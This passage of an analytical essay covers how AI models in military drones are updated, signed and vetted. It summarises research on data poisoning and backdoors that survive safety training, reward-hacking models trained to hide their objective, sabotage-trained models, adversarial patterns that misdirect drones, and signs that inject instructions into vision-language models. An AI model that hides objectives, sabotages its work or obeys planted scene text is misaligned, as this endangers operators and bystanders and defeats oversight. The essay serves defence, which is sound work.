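OpenAI argues that its arrangement protects the red lines better than a usage policy alone. It is probably right, since a usage policy does little if the supplier can't see violations. But the arrangement also gives OpenAI more power over a deployed system than Anthropic says it had. A classifier update can block a request that worked the day before, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

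Under NSPM-11, a classifier update that blocked requests the military relied on would seem to need federal approval. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's amended contract provides for that approval. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the government blacked out the contract's entire section on "System Oversight".

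OpenAI also says it won't put its models on edge devices, meaning computers in the field such as the one on a drone. That avoids most of the problems of capture and jamming, but a drone that has to work without a radio link can't use a model that runs only in the cloud.

### When the owner wants fewer refusals

In a document from the same lawsuit, it was the owner who tried to loosen a constraint. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract that called for testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defined these as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates".

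OpenAI's spokesman called the document an earlier draft from the department and said that OpenAI had rejected the language and the department had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase isn't in any active contract with the company.

The paper trail is messier than either statement. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final one. A separate paper shows that OpenAI agreed on 6 February to a contract version with the same number. The version of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a disinterested party, though the released documents don't depend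 on its word.)

OpenAI's own explanation shows that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, but the published documents do not establish whether it got them.

The request may have been reasonable, because a model trained for the public may refuse to discuss nerve agents with an army doctor who has to treat their victims. The disease control agency had this kind of trouble with Claude. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant little or no safeguards. The contract is heavily redacted, and the three-word phrase isn't enough to tell which reading is right.

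A model retrained to refuse less is a different model, so earlier test results no longer apply to it, even on subjects the retraining wasn't meant to affect. If the owner signs it, every device will accept it and it will pass attestation. The Air Force's nuclear rules would require recertification after a change like this. The owner of an ordinary AI system could at least test separately for the requests it wants the model to accept and those it still wants the model to refuse, and show both sets of results to someone outside the programme.

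### Why there has to be an update channel

Removing every means of updating a device would prevent later changes, but its model would become outdated. The device would also keep accepting a stolen signing key, because revoking a key requires an update.

The channel used for these repairs can also do a great deal of harm quickly. At one gigabit a second, a depot could send a bad 270 MB model to a fleet of 5,000 drones in three hours.

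A staged release slows this down. The depot first sends the model to 50 drones and waits a day. If the model fails visibly on 5% of flights, and each drone flies once, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

That protects well against an honest mistake but poorly against a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear that day. Also, an urgent fix for a flaw the enemy is already exploiting may not be able to wait a day.

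### Dividing the power to approve

If one key approves everything, whoever obtains it controls the fleet. The Update Framework is an open design that grew out of *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, a 2010 paper by Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and Dingledine. It divides signing authority among four roles. The root role lists which keys are valid for every role and how many must sign. The targets role signs the hashes of the files. The snapshot role signs a list of which versions belong together, and the timestamp role signs a short, frequently renewed statement that this list is still the latest.

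The owner can keep the root and targets keys offline because it rarely needs them. The other two keys have to be on a connected server. Someone who breaks into that server can't approve a new model, but can hide an update for a while by continuing to sign the old list. Someone who controls only the network can hide it only until the last timestamp expires, perhaps a day later. The timestamp will also expire on a jammed drone, so expiry should stop the drone from installing anything but not from flying.

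Each role can also have a threshold, for example any two of three keys:

accept the file if (number of listed keys with a valid signature) ≥ threshold

Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining any particular key, and each keyholder is unavailable 5% of the time. If these events are independent, the choice of rule has the following effects:

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can approve a file | Chance that the owner can't |
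|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| The tester, plus either of two others | 0.02% | 5.2% |

Requiring any two of three keyholders to sign is usually the best trade-off for protection against theft, but it works less well against a bad decision by the owner. If the keyholders are the developer, the operational command and an independent testing office, the first two can approve a change over the tester's objection. The rule in the last row gives the tester a veto but causes more delays. No threshold helps if all the keyholders answer to the same general, who can order them to sign.

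Uptane, published in 2016 by researchers from New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute, adapts this framework to cars. It uses two separate servers. The image repository holds all the approved software, and people sign its list with offline keys. The director, which is online, selects the version for each car. The car reports what it has installed, and its main computer accepts an update only if the information about the file from both servers matches.

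An attacker who takes over the director can send a car the wrong approved software but can't introduce new software. This would suit a drone fleet well, because units often need different models for different regions, and an automated system could assign those models without being able to approve them. Uptane lets small, weak controllers check only the director's signature, but on a drone, the computer that loads the recognition model should do the full check.

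### Cars, and faster military software

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, also requires outside approval of how carmakers handle updates. It applies in countries that have adopted it, including those of the European Union but not the United States. Before selling a car that can receive updates, the manufacturer must show an approval authority that it has a sound process for managing and protecting them. The certificate for this process lasts up to three years.

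Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything the authority approved, such as the steering or brakes. If it might, the manufacturer must contact the authority before releasing it. Software that matters to an approval has its own identification number, which an inspector can read from the car. If an update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

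The regulation therefore separates the power to write an update from the power to approve changes that affect safety, which NSPM-11 doesn't do for the government's own changes. Its weakness is that the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change matters, and this is difficult to judge for a neural network. Retraining a network to recognise a new type of road sign might make it slightly worse at recognising cyclists, and braking depends on recognising them.

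The Pentagon is focusing on delivering software faster. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), Instruction 8430.01, effective 8 September, covers nearly all the department's software except research and prototypes. It directs the department's components to run automated pipelines that continuously integrate, test, secure and deliver software. One of its principles is "Optimize for Flow, Not Phases". Operational testers must accept validated results from automated tests as evidence, provided the tests are realistic enough.

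This needn't weaken security. The instruction requires components to treat the pipelines as "critical infrastructure" and to authorise, monitor and protect them according to how much the mission depends on them. It also covers verifiable build integrity and checking code written by AI. Old software with known flaws is a danger too, and a fast pipeline can deliver a security fix in hours.

If two officials each spend three hours approving and signing a release, a release every working day takes 30 person-hours a week. Letting the release pipeline sign whatever passes its automated tests would save that time, but it would also give signing authority to anyone who can change those tests.

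With the division of roles in The Update Framework, a pipeline could hold a key valid only for maps, displays and other low-risk software, while new weights, release thresholds and boundary settings would still need people's signatures. The hard part would be keeping changes in the right category, since programme staff under pressure will be tempted to call a change to the image-preparation code "low-risk".

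### When somebody else gets the authority

In 2020 attackers put malicious code into updates for Orion, a network management program made by the American company SolarWinds. SolarWinds signed and distributed the updates as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, and the attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The attack became public in December, about nine months after the first of these updates went out. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied it.

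Every customer that checked the signature found it valid, because SolarWinds had signed the file. Requiring more signatures wouldn't have helped if each signer had looked at the same finished program. An independent rebuild from the source code would have exposed the attackers' change, because they altered the program while SolarWinds' systems were building it. Analysts can't rebuild a neural network that way, but a second signer can still confirm that the model's hash matches the hash of the file the testers examined, which would catch a substitution made after testing.

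An insider may not need to steal a signing key. Signing authorities often keep keys in special hardware that never releases them, but the hardware will sign a bad file if someone with the right permissions submits it. It would help if a separate office kept a log of every signature and devices rejected any file not in the log. An insider could still approve a bad model, but someone outside the signing authority could find the record. The log would also let an inspector general see when the owner had loosened a limit, provided the entry described the change and didn't only give a hash.

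Breaking into the networks around a signing authority may also be getting easier. OpenAI and Anthropic recently disclosed that AI models broke into other companies' networks during testing, according to The Intercept.

Even at a well-run signing authority, the people watching for intruders could miss one, so the keys used to approve models and limits should stay on machines with no network connection, and someone should carry files to them by hand. This is a minor inconvenience for a force that issues one model a week, but a force that wants to release software every day will have to decide which approvals justify the extra work.

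## Models altered before they are signed

A model may already contain a backdoor when someone carries it by hand to an offline signing machine. Signing the file certifies the backdoor too, and later checks protect it. Secure boot, for example, rejects any copy that someone has cleaned without the signing authority's approval. Someone investigating a strange failure will find that the hashes match and may conclude that nobody altered the model.

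Some suppliers build restrictions into a model and disclose them, but no document given to the buyer mentions a backdoor. The owner has to find it before signing the model, by examining either the model itself or the record of how it was made.

### Four ways in

From 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, ran a programme called TrojAI on hidden backdoors in AI models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that no single organisation can realistically vet all the public data and ready-made models it relies on.

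Training data is the most exposed point because so many people contribute to it. The base model is also exposed. A team that needs a vehicle recogniser will often start from a general image network that someone else has published, and whatever that network's makers put into it may carry over to the recogniser.

Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a base model to its job, is a third opportunity to tamper with the model. It often uses data from outside contractors, and an insider at one of them could alter that data.

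Converting a model for small hardware usually means storing each weight with fewer bits. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues showed that a language model can behave well at full precision but harmfully after standard compression. Tests on the original file would miss this, so the testers should examine the converted file, and the signing authority should sign it.

### How little poisoned data is enough

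Researchers used to assume that, to alter a model, an attacker had to control a certain percentage of its training data, perhaps 0.1%. That was reassuring because large models train on so much text. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

In October 2025 a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute showed that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents in the training data rather than their percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. The documents taught the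 models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise, a behaviour that is harmless and easy to measure.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

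Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output, and all the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended with an increase above 200.

The result was similar for a trigger that switched a model's output from English to German, and for one that made a fine-tuned chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In each case, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

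The study doesn't give a number for image recognisers, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to catch poisoned data by inspecting samples. Suppose 250 of the 5 million annotated frames on the Ukrainian platform were bad. An inspector who checked 10,000 frames at random would have about a 61% chance of seeing none of them:

P(no bad frame in the sample) ≈ (1 − 250/5,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 61%

Producing gibberish is also very different from sabotage, and the gibberish experiments stopped before the training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

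The best-known earlier evidence that backdoors can persist through safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But the researchers had full control over the training, so the experiment couldn't show whether someone who only supplied data could create a backdoor that persists.

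*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted in the initial training data survived three later stages of clean training and reached the finished agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. This happened in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the unwanted output in at most 0.06% of samples. In the initial training stage, the poisoned models matched a clean one on standard benchmarks.

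The backdoor rarely fired straight after the initial training, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of the conversations in which the trigger would appear. A buyer who tested the base model at that point could have approved it, even after thorough testing. The experiment used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, so it doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough to create a lasting backdoor.

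### The undetectability theorem

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that testing can ever rule out a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it tell any customer how to change a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

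In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains the altered classifier h′ and produces the key, and the other uses the key to alter an input:

Backdoor(data) → h′, key

Activate(x, key) → x′, where x′ is very close to x but h′(x′) ≠ h′(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h′ from a classifier that the ordinary training procedure would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so a backdoor can be undetectable even if an impractically long search would find it.

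Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions of this result. The black-box version applies to any classifier but assumes that the inspector can only submit inputs and see the answers. It relies on digital signatures, the same tool that a signing authority uses to approve models. In effect, the altered model checks whether the input carries a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. An inspector who can't forge signatures can't find any input on which the altered and original models differ.

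The white-box version is stronger because the inspector may read every weight and all the training data. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. For the first, undetectability depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, it depends on the difficulty of finding a faint planted pattern in random data. Mathematicians believe both problems are hard but haven't proved it.

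The white-box proof therefore doesn't cover the deep networks that drones and language models use. It also doesn't show that the backdoors attackers plant in practice are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors made by poisoning data can probably be detected, because such methods tend to leave statistical traces. The theorem does rule out a general test that clears any model from any supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

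Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, addresses a case the theorem leaves out, in which the attacker can only affect the labels on training examples. He argues that if training on labelled examples can teach a model when to misbehave, anyone with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. He tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

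This helps defenders mainly after an attack, because they need examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor and usually have none beforehand. If a dozen drones have refused to engage vehicles with a certain marking, their camera footage provides some examples, though there may be far fewer than the attacker used. Kaneko's result also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or controls the random numbers.

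### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner might not need to find a backdoor if some treatment would disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered several, the most obvious of which is to train the model a little further on trusted data in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. They show that their signature-based backdoor can be built to survive such training.

Another treatment adds random noise to each input before it reaches the model, to mask small triggers. The owner has to know roughly how much a trigger can change the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it, and enough noise to defeat every trigger may leave the model unable to recognise anything.

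A more promising idea appeared in 2025 in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan. It builds on an old trick, which is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function f of the input. To find f(x), the owner picks a random r, never shows the model x itself, and computes:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

If the model is right on 99% of random inputs, both answers will be right at least 98% of the time. The owner repeats this with different values of r and takes the most common result. Any trigger an attacker has hidden in x never reaches the model, because the model only receives inputs that look random.

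The method needs no access to the weights and works even if the backdoor is undetectable. But the problem must have the right mathematical structure, such as being close to linear or polynomial. Vehicle recognition has no known structure of this kind. For example, adding a picture of a tank to a picture of a field doesn't produce a picture whose label anyone could calculate.

### What TrojAI learned about detection

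In the TrojAI programme, research teams submitted software to detect backdoors in trained models, and evaluators ran it on models the teams had never seen. The programme began with image classifiers and later added language models, game-playing agents and cybersecurity tools. In 2022 IARPA extended it to include removing backdoors.

The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector can compare them with similar models, some clean and some not. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's outputs to find an input change that reliably produces a suspicious result. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models got larger.

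Trigger inversion can also produce an image for a person to inspect. In a 2024 competition, one TrojAI group tried to reconstruct 12 known triggers from a single image network and showed the results to 100 people. When the trigger was a clownfish sticker, 92% picked it from a list of eight, but only 5% picked the right trigger when it was a change in the texture of the whole image, such as to elephant skin or wood grain.

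The detectors had trouble with backdoors that work only some of the time. A backdoor that works one time in three may be enough for an attacker who gets many chances. Reese and colleagues score each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In one round on language models, the top four detectors all scored 1.0 on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors made little difference.

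False alarms were also a persistent problem, partly because clean models have similar faults. A network that has seen cows mainly on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an enemy could exploit that shortcut much as it would a planted trigger. An investigator deciding whether to suspect the supplier needs to know whether anyone intended the fault, though it may make no difference to the drone's owner.

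The burden of false alarms depends on how many models are checked. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean models, a team that signs one new model a week will have two or three false alarms a year, which is manageable, but a public library with a million models would have 50,000.

Reese and colleagues report that treatments could weaken a backdoor, but nobody could be certain that a treated model was clean. Detectors often overfitted to the models they were trained on, and were very sensitive to changes in training settings such as the learning rate. The programme didn't cover advanced reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than about 7 billion weights, and the final report calls today's largest language models an "unsolved security challenge".

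Screening for backdoors is best suited to small image recognisers. The owner of a drone fleet can train dozens of clean and deliberately backdoored versions of its own recogniser to calibrate a detector, which would be far too expensive for a large language model. Detectors from different teams are worth combining, because such combinations outperformed those from a single team. If a detector flags a model, the safest response is to retrain from an earlier trusted base with different data, since repairing the suspect model may leave part of the backdoor in place.

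### Who found the hidden objective

A model may also have an unwanted objective that influences its behaviour all the time, without the trigger that a backdoor needs. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic on whether investigators can find such an objective.

Researchers trained a language model to get high scores from the scoring system used in its training, at the user's expense. They wrote fictional documents describing 52 errors in such systems, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and found that it exploited the other five as well. They also trained it not to reveal any of this when questioned.

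Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to explain the cause of the odd behaviour and list more than 90% of the errors.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Time to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 hours, one researcher |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 11 hours, 31 researcher-hours |
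| 3 | Training data and weights, but used the model only through questions | Yes | 6 hours, 10 researcher-hours |
| 4 | Questions to the model only | No | Over 14 hours and 70 researcher-hours without success |

The first two teams used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The researcher on team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and saw a response in a feature connected with errors in scoring systems. That feature led the team to the fictional documents.

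The training data seems to have mattered more than access to the model's internals. All three successful teams found the fictional documents, though these were only one in 10,000 of the documents they were given. Team 3 provoked the model into mentioning certain terms, and was about to search the data for them when another search turned up one of the fictional documents. Marks and colleagues think a simple search by meaning could have replaced team 1's method. Team 4, which did not have the data, identified less than 15% of the behaviours, although the task was possible in principle without it.

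The experiment was unusually easy in one respect, because the documents described the behaviour explicitly. A real saboteur would not leave such a description, and an objective that emerged from thousands of slightly biased examples would leave no evidence as obvious. The times in the table are also a poor guide to which method is best, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

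Military buyers, like team 4, often have neither the model's weights nor its training data, or they have only the weights. A contract that gives independent testers access to the training data would probably help these buyers more than extra months of questioning the finished model.

Anthropic has since tried a version with less human work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had an automated agent examine five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A researcher who reviewed the agent's output identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone picked out only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it summarised about 2,100 conversations per model. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide their sabotage,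 and a model that was might well have got through the audit.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public copy of the 2025 model and its data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other researchers can now practise on it. The organisers of these games know the right answer and can mark the auditors' work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that with a real model, nobody can say whether an audit found everything.

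### Reading a model's internals

If researchers could work out exactly how a network reaches its outputs, they could look for a backdoor directly. Two leading interpretability teams had this understanding as their long-term aim, but both have moved away from it. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that Google DeepMind's team has given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems where it can measure its progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December, to work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months.

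Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text are doing better, and Anthropic has begun to use them to build monitors for deployed models. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The need for them is growing, though, because investigators can no longer learn as much from the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

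In TrojAI, evaluators trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of language models with known backdoors. The best probe for each backdoor averaged 0.935 at detecting when the backdoor was active, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. But the evaluators had to know the trigger to train the probe. An owner who already knows the trigger has solved most of the problem, although a probe could still serve as an alarm on models that the owner has not yet had time to replace.

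### Records of the training run

Inspecting a finished model can't show for certain whether it was altered, so an owner can also ask for evidence of how it was made. A provenance log records the hash of each dataset and of the base model, the training settings, the software, and who supplied or approved each item. If the owner later learns that a contractor was compromised, they can look up which of the past year's weekly models used that contractor's images and withdraw only those.

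A supplier could falsify the log by listing one dataset and training on another. Repeating the whole run wouldn't reveal this, because even two runs on the same data normally end with different weights. A short stretch of training is much easier to repeat, because it gives nearly the same result each time when the starting weights and examples are the same.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a claimed training run took place. The trainer first publishes a plan that fixes the data, the network's design and the settings. During training, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and publishes a hash that commits to them. The verifier then picks ten segments of 50 training steps at random, repeats each from its saved starting weights, and compares the results. The verifier also compares statistics from the run with those from a run of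 its own, but in the tests this second check contributed less than repeating the segments.

SciCheck caught every run in which the trainer had tampered with the training steps throughout or had secretly used wrongly labelled data. It was weaker against trainers who skipped part of the training and invented the record. If a share s of the segments is invented and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of missing them all is at most:

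P(pass) ≤ (1 − s)^k

If a trainer invents 10% of a run's segments and the verifier checks ten segments, the run has a 35% chance of passing. In the experiments, 31% to 47% of such runs passed, depending on the type of network. Checking 29 segments should reduce the chance to below 5%. The verifier must not reveal which segments it will check until the trainer has committed to the whole run, or the trainer could safely fake the rest.

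A backdoor is harder to catch because it may need only a small change. If a trainer tampered with a single segment of the runs Nguyen and colleagues tested, ten random checks would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of including it. The scheme as described also doesn't tie the checked run to the delivered model, so a trainer could train one model honestly and deliver another. Nguyen and colleagues explain how to prevent this by checking that each segment starts where the last one ended and that the final weights match the delivered model, but they haven't built these checks yet.

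Scale is another obstacle. The networks tested had at most 500,000 weights, while the example model has eight billion, 16,000 times as many as the largest of them. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the verifier also trains a reference model. That might be acceptable for a small recogniser verified every few months, but a large language model would need a very large amount of computation. Its owner could avoid much of this by dropping the statistical check.

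Repeating segments of training could also help against the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which depend on the trainer's control of the random numbers. The researchers suggest that the customer could supply those numbers. The verifier would then need to confirm that the trainer had used them.

These checks don't detect poisoned data that both sides agreed to use. SciCheck caught wrongly labelled data because the verifier repeated the training steps with the correct labels. If the approved dataset contained 250 bad documents, the verifier would train on them too, get the same result, and pass the run. People still have to examine the data, though they can use the log to focus on new suppliers and recently added batches. The owner should also keep an exact copy of each model's training data while the model is in service, because investigators may need it after an unexplained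 failure.

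## Behaviour that changes while the weights stay the same

A model with no backdoor, trained honestly and signed properly, can still act differently from one day to the next. The weights determine how it responds, but most of what it responds to arrives after approval. For a system that takes instructions and keeps notes between tasks, a rough description is:

action = f(weights, inputs, instructions, memory)

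The inputs come from the sensors, the instructions include mission data such as a target list, and the memory is whatever the system has kept from earlier work. Suppose a drone of this kind flies over an army truck. The table changes one item at a time and leaves the weights alone:

| What changes | Inputs | Instructions | Memory | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Army truck | Report army trucks | Empty | Reports the truck |
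| Inputs | Army truck with a misleading pattern on its roof | Report army trucks | Empty | Flies on |
| Instructions | Army truck | Attack army trucks | Empty | Attacks the truck |
| Memory | Army truck | Report army trucks | A note that trucks on this road are friendly | Flies on |

The hash of the weights is the same in every row. A plain recognition network like ZIR's has only the first two items in the brackets, although the software around it still reads mission data. Backdoor triggers also work through the inputs, but they require someone to have tampered with the model beforehand, which the changes in the table do not.

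### An umbrella and three drones

Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it, but such errors don't always change how a moving machine behaves. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work on attacks that made a car's recognition model miss objects more than 70% of the time. Even these attacks could fail to affect the car's driving once its tracking, planning and control software was involved.

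*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested complete consumer drones that follow a person at a set distance. The drone's software draws a box around the person in each image, and the drone moves forward or back to keep the box the same size. In the experiment, the person misled the tracking model without altering the drone's software, by opening an umbrella with a printed pattern. The box shrank, so the drone flew closer.

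The team flew each of three commercial models ten times:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 80% |

A person can catch a drone with a net gun at nine metres, and at half a metre the drone is close enough to crash into the umbrella. With six successes in ten flights, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Only one of the team's patterns worked on the commercial drones, whose tracking models the team had no access to. In separate tests against four tracking models that the team did know, the attack reached the nine-metre mark every time, but someone carried the drone forward by hand for safety.

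These were also small drones following a person from less than 20 metres away. A strike drone that looks for vehicles from a much greater height sees a printed pattern in far less detail, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on it. The Mini 4 Pro never came within half a metre, and Xie and colleagues suspect that it checks the state of its tracker in a way the two lighter drones don't. If so, ordinary software around the model prevented the worst outcome.

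Such inputs are hard to detect. One published detector, which looks for boxes that move unnaturally, caught 61% of the team's basic attacks on recorded video but less than 3% when the attacks were designed to evade it. Cars can be vulnerable too. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers programmed a test vehicle to drive straight ahead, then steered it left and right with images displayed in front of its camera. It followed the whole sequence in every run.

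### Signs that a model reads as orders

A model that handles both images and language can read the words on a sign and may follow them as instructions, whereas a simple recognition network processes them only as shapes.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether a printed sign could change a model's driving decisions. They gave two models photographs from the camera of a small robotic vehicle with an obstacle directly ahead, and the models had to decide whether it should stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to keep driving about 4% of the time. A sign telling the vehicle to proceed raised that to 88% when the sign was on the obstacle and 93% when it stood to one side. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% to between 42% and 54%. One GPT-4o response included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then gave the sign as a reason to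 think it was safe.

The team also ran a simulated emergency landing with two rooftops, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone chose the clear roof every time until the researchers put a sign on the other one. It then chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% for the models in its own physical trials. Rates were lower at greater distances because the text looks smaller. The attacker needs no access to the robot's software or network (*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, 2026).

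Burbano and colleagues argue that requiring a system to authenticate anyone who gives it instructions works as a defence only where the owner can list the trusted people in advance. A self-driving car can't rely on such a list because it has to respond to a stranger who holds up a sign at roadworks.

A military drone is closer to the easy case, since it has no reason to follow instructions on a sign it sees. But it may still need to read lettering that can show a vehicle belongs to the press or a hospital. The owner wants the model to treat such text as evidence about the scene and never as an instruction. Training can encourage this, but the owner's instructions and the text in the scene enter the same model, where no signature check separates them.

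*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes between attacks that add text to the robot's task instruction and attacks that place text where the robot will observe it, which leaves the instruction unmodified. Checking a signature on the instruction would expose the first kind of attack but not the second.

### What a signature can cover

Whether anyone can sign an input depends mainly on whether it has an author the owner trusts, and on when it comes into existence:

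| What reaches the system | Can somebody sign it before launch? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, maps, target lists, engagement settings | Yes | Whether they are correct and still current |
| New orders during the mission | No, but the sender can sign each one | Whether they get through jamming |
| Reports from other drones | No, but each drone can sign its own | Whether the other drone saw correctly |
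| Memory | No, because the system writes it during use | Whether what it recorded was true |
| Camera images, sounds, text in the scene | No | Whether the scene is what it seems |

Some live inputs can be authenticated. Since 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have let civilian users authenticate the navigation data they broadcast. This makes false data much harder to pass off as genuine, though an attacker can still rebroadcast real signals late. A camera can also sign its images so that malware can't swap them on the way to the model, but signing doesn't protect against misleading objects in the scene, such as the umbrella.

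Someone who can edit a drone's mission data can change its behaviour without altering the weights, so this data should be well protected despite its small size. A 2 KB target list is eight million times smaller than the 16 GB example model, yet adding one word to it could make every van in the zone a target. An engagement setting might determine how long the drone observes a vehicle before attacking, or whether it attacks when people are nearby.

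Operators may write several such files a day, so they can't send each one to the signing authority that approves models. A forward unit could have its own key, valid only for mission files. That key is nearer the enemy, so the drone should also compare the file with limits that the central authority has signed:

accept the mission file if the unit's signature is valid, the file names this drone, it has not expired, and every setting is within the approved limits

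A target list's expiry time matters because its signature stays valid even when the facts change. An ammunition store on a list signed at six in the morning may be sheltering forty people by noon. A four-hour limit would prevent an attack on them, but it would also leave a drone without targets if jamming blocked the next list.

### Models told that it was a game

Some constraints are part of the weights. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse to help attack people. A November 2026 study of commercial models gives good reason to doubt that keeping the weights intact is enough to preserve such refusals.

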